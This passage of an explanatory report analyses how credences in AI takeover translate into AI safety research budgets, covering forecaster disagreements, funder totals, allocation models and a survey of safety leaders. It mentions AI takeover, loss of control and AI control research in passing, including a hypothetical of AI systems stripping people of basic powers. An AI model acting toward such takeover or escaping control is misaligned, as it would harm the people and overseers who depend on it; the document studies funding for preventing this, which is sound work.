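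These forecasts are fragile, because each group had only 11 members and participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. When they spent an hour on the question about two AI disasters, the worried group's answer was 17%, compared with 37% in the quick version, and the sceptics' was 1.3%, compared with 0.32%. Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Two worried participants said they would be slightly less worried if METR found dangerous abilities, because that would show that testing worked.

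A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the lack of convergence was evidence against the worried group's view. He argued that long arguments about the future are generally unreliable, and that one that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to overcome this. This is a fair reason to lower a very high estimate. But those records come mostly from questions about the next year or two, and superforecasters have since badly underestimated AI's progress.

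The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as halving the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. Their largest disagreement was about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

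## How a credence becomes a research budget

The worried forecasters and the sceptics may still disagree in 2100, but research funders have to divide this year's money. Besides a credence in AI takeover, they need to know what the research could achieve, what others already pay for, and who is free to do the work.

### Where the money comes from

More than half of the known grants for AI safety come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to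 Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications and chose 60. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the money, about a fifth, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian and Australian governments. The institute promised another round for summer 2026, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

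The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025, for all causes. By mid-2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the programme, divides this work into biosecurity, cybersecurity, effects on young people and the safety of AI models. Only the last is mainly about keeping control of AI, and OpenAI defines even that broadly enough to include industry standards. Zaremba writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mostly on solving alignment, which he now considers one part of the problem.

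The biggest gap in the figures is AI companies' spending on their own safety research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power. Their safety budgets are just as hard to find. The sums could be large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. If 2% of that went to studying loss of control, it would roughly match what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The companies' joint AI Safety Fund has had a little over $10 million since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

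*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to get around this secrecy by counting what companies publish. A reader objected that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, though many do publish safety work. If so, safety's share of publications could be far higher than its share of spending.

Even grant totals differ, mostly because people count different things. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, lists 11 funders and describes many of its figures as best guesses. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* uses a much narrower definition of what counts.

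| Total | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving in 2024, by its own count | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| The same funder in 2024, according to Transformer | About $12 million | Technical alignment and oversight projects |
| Coefficient Giving in 2025, by its own count | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| The same funder in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* | $400 million | Public grants from two of its funds |
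| All 11 funders in 2025, adding up the bulletin's rows | About $550 million | AI safety broadly, with some money counted twice |
| All 11 funders in 2026, added up in the same way | About $1.8 billion | Plans and estimates |

Transformer's figure is a fourteenth of Coefficient Giving's for the same year, so the choice of which to quote can make the field look neglected or well funded. The forecast for 2026 is also uncertain. It includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the bulletin got that number by doubling Longview's total for the first half of the year. None of these totals separates research on takeover from work on other dangers, such as people misusing AI.

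Much more money for AI safety may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which Anthropic did in November 2026. Stan notes that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much those companies are worth. A crash in their shares would leave less money for checking their systems, and donors who hold the shares have a reason to hope the checks find nothing that would cost the companies money.

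### Dividing a budget

A simple model shows how a credence affects the division of this money. Suppose that each doubling of a programme's funding does the same amount of good, so going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. These are called logarithmic returns. The good done by the next dollar is then:

probability × loss × tractability / money already spent

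Tractability here means how much of the danger each doubling of spending removes. If the next dollar would do more good in one programme than in another, a funder should move money to the first until the next dollar would do equal good in both. Her budget is then divided in proportion to probability × loss × tractability.

Imagine that she is choosing between research on loss of control and research on other AI harms, and that she would split the money equally if her credence in loss of control were 1%. At any other credence *p*, with everything else the same, the share for loss of control is:

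share = *p* / (*p* + 1%)

This gives loss of control 11% of the budget at the sceptical forecasters' probability of 0.12%, and 95% at the worried group's 20%. The next table also shows the results if the research is much less or much more effective than she assumed.

| Credence in loss of control | Share if research is a tenth as effective | Share if it is as effective as assumed | Share if it is ten times as effective |
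|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1% | 11% | 55% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |

The budget depends on the product of credence and tractability, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. Someone with a credence of 1% would split the money equally, and so would someone at 10% who thinks the research is a tenth as effective. A sceptic at 0.12% would give the research 11%, as would someone at 20% who thinks it is 167 times less effective than the sceptic does. Surveys and tournaments have produced thousands of estimates of the danger, but estimates of how much of it a research programme would remove are mostly assumptions, like those in Jones's model. Tractability therefore probably deserves more attention than it gets.

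The shares also depend on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody has measured for this research. If they diminished more slowly, so that the good done grew as the square root of the funding, the sceptic's share would fall from 11% to 1.4%. If they didn't diminish at all, anyone with a credence above 1% would give everything to research on loss of control, and anyone below that would give it nothing.

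A small funder also has to account for what others spend, because the return on her grant depends on the total spent on a programme. Suppose others already spend $1 billion on loss of control and $500 million on other AI harms, and she has $100 million to add. At a credence of 1%, she wants the total of $1.6 billion divided equally, so all her money should go to other harms. At 20%, it should all go to loss of control. She would split her money between the two only if her credence were between about 1.7% and 2.2%. Her grants may therefore look extreme even if her view of the whole field is moderate, and another donor's spending may change them completely.

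### Paying for a better estimate

A funder who is unsure of her credence could spend some of the money on improving it. The value of information is how much better she can expect her decisions to be if she learns it before deciding. If every possible result would leave her budget the same, the information has no value to her as a funder.

In this example, she would again split her budget equally if the probability were 1%. She has $100 million and thinks the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% are equally likely to be right. Without more information, she should act on the average, about 10%, and give loss of control 91% of the budget. If she could learn for certain from a study which group was right, she would give loss of control 95% if it was the worried group and 11% if it was the sceptics. The table shows the most she should pay for three such studies, assuming logarithmic returns.

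| Estimates she is choosing between | How often the study picks the right one | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | Always | $9.9 million |
| 0.12% and 20% | 70% of the time | $0.7 million |
| 5% and 20% | Always | $1.5 million |

A perfect study would be worth almost a tenth of her budget, but one that is right 70% of the time would be worth less than a hundredth, since it would usually change her allocation only slightly. Someone choosing between 5% and 20% has less reason to find out which is right, because she would give most of the money to loss of control either way. So research that tests the danger is worth more than research that assumes it when the possible answers would lead to very different budgets and the test is reliable. This calculation covers only one funder, and a public result that changed how all the funders allocate the $1.8 billion they expect to give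 could be worth far more.

To test the danger, research needs a question whose answer would change people's minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such questions in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study funded by Open Philanthropy. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would greatly change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases conditional on an earlier event. The interviews led to 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give extinction if it did or didn't happen.

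McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer could be expected to change a person's forecast. A question about an event that would transform the forecast but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with an answer by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Forecasters on those websites choose questions that interest them, and the result suggests that such questions are often poor guides to the long-term danger.

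Even the best questions would settle little. The top one, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and people responding badly, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The next, at 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would take away basic powers from many people in some country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. These scores are rough because only eight people made the estimates, which were difficult and done very quickly. But they are consistent with the adversarial collaboration, where the best question was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

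A funder can't always buy the answer to a high-scoring question. Some questions are about events that nobody can responsibly cause, such as AI killing large numbers of people, and some can't be answered before 2030. The funder can still pay people to watch for early signs of such events, or to design tests that show the same tendencies on a small scale. Which questions are worth funding also depends on the funder's existing views. Superforecasters in the study cared more about concrete harms, while the experts, whose average probability of extinction was 17%, also cared about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. A result about alignment might therefore change a worried funder's budget but not a sceptic's.

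Coefficient Giving funds both kinds of work on a similar scale. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research's work on controlling AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose measurements help people judge how fast AI is improving. The two kinds of work overlap, because Redwood's experiments can also show how dangerous current systems are.

### Splitting money between worldviews

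A funder may be unsure about values as well as facts, and better forecasts won't help her decide how much future generations matter. Suppose she would spend 20% of her budget on preventing loss of control if she counted only people alive today. If she also counted future generations, she would consider loss of control a million times worse and spend nearly her whole budget on preventing it. She thinks the second view has only a 1% chance of being right.

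If she multiplies each view's values by her credence in it and adds them up, loss of control gets 99.96% of the budget, because the values are so large under the view she almost rejects. She could instead divide the budget among the views in proportion to her credence in each, then spend each share according to that view. Loss of control would then get about 21%. Philanthropists call this approach worldview diversification.

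One reason to divide the money is that the figure of a million may be meaningless, because it assumes that both views measure good in the same unit. A funder who is unsure whether future people count has no obvious way to find such a unit. Dividing the money also leaves her with staff who know each field if she later changes her mind. And it resembles a fair bargain, since a view with modest support gets modest funding even when the stakes are enormous according to another view.

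The earlier example of three grants shows one drawback of this approach. A funder with a credence of 1% preferred work on present harms, and one with a credence of 20% preferred research on controlling AI. If each spent half of a shared budget on their favourite, the average benefit would be 2.2 by the first funder's estimate and 6 by the second's. If they put everything into the interpretability project, it would be 3.2 and 6.4. Both estimates favour the interpretability project over the split, though neither funder ranked it first, so separate budgets work badly unless the people who run them talk to each other. The size of each share also needs a justification, and dividing the budget by credence is only one option.

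Coefficient Giving's spending fits this pattern. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it funds, and it was also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a separate $10–30 million call from the same funder for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Those projects don't have to outscore takeover research on a single measure to be funded. But Coefficient Giving says it is growing across its causes for a more practical reason. It expects new donors and wants organisations in every field to be ready for them. Most of its AI teams hedge across different dates by which very powerful systems might arrive, while one plans for the next few years.

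### What safety leaders would do with more money

The people who worry most about AI don't necessarily want more money spent on preventing AI takeover. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who gave permission. The median probability they gave for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%.

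The organisers also asked whether the community working on existential risk should give each danger more or fewer resources than it does now, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Human takeover using AI, such as a dictatorship that can never be overthrown, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to get more resources. When asked to pick up to three kinds of work that most needed extra resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy work were near the top.

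The average of −0.14 is too close to zero to mean much by itself. If eight of the 59 people had answered one step higher, it would have been zero. The gap between −0.14 and +0.78 is much harder to attribute to chance. Answers about misaligned AI also differed with expected timing. People who gave AI an even chance of being able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned towards fewer.

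Critics doubted that the sample represented the leaders of the field. One thought the organisers had selected people who already shared a set of beliefs, and that these people had then read essays by prominent members of their group recommending more work on human takeover. He guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that attendees' votes had made the most popular essays prominent. Another critic listed groups that he thought deserved more attention, including people who want to pause AI and academic machine-learning researchers. People who work mainly on AI's present harms were also unlikely to attend a meeting about existential risk. This selection probably raised the 25%. It doesn't easily explain why people at such a meeting would want less spent on misaligned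 AI, though the essays may have increased support for work on human takeover.

The question about resources was also ambiguous. Some people may have imagined a larger budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one danger meant less for another. The question about risk didn't mention AI, so its 25% can include both nuclear war and a permanent dictatorship that uses AI, which would disempower nearly everyone. A respondent who answered 25% might therefore consider takeover by AI itself much less likely.

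Even without these problems, a person can give a risk a high credence and still want less funding for it. Suppose someone gives misaligned AI takeover a 10% chance and human takeover using AI a 5% chance, and considers them equally bad and equally tractable. If returns to funding are logarithmic, she will want twice as much spent on the first as on the second. If she believes the community already spends nine times as much, she should answer "less" for misaligned AI and "more" for human takeover.

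Extra money also does little if nobody is available to spend it well. In their essays for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacked talent more than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from May 2026, one of its staff estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money would usually sit unspent for another year.

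A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for another funder found this hard to believe, because he could immediately name five organisations with good uses for another $10 million. The reply was that some organisations were looking for other donors, some could use the money but less well than Coefficient Giving's other grantees, and some were waiting for a grantmaker to have time for them. Only the last group shows a shortage of grantmakers. The second suggests that returns are already diminishing, which a funder could check by asking what the last few grants achieved. She can't learn this from the summit survey, because its organisers didn't ask respondents how much they thought the community was already spending on each danger or what they thought another million dollars would do.
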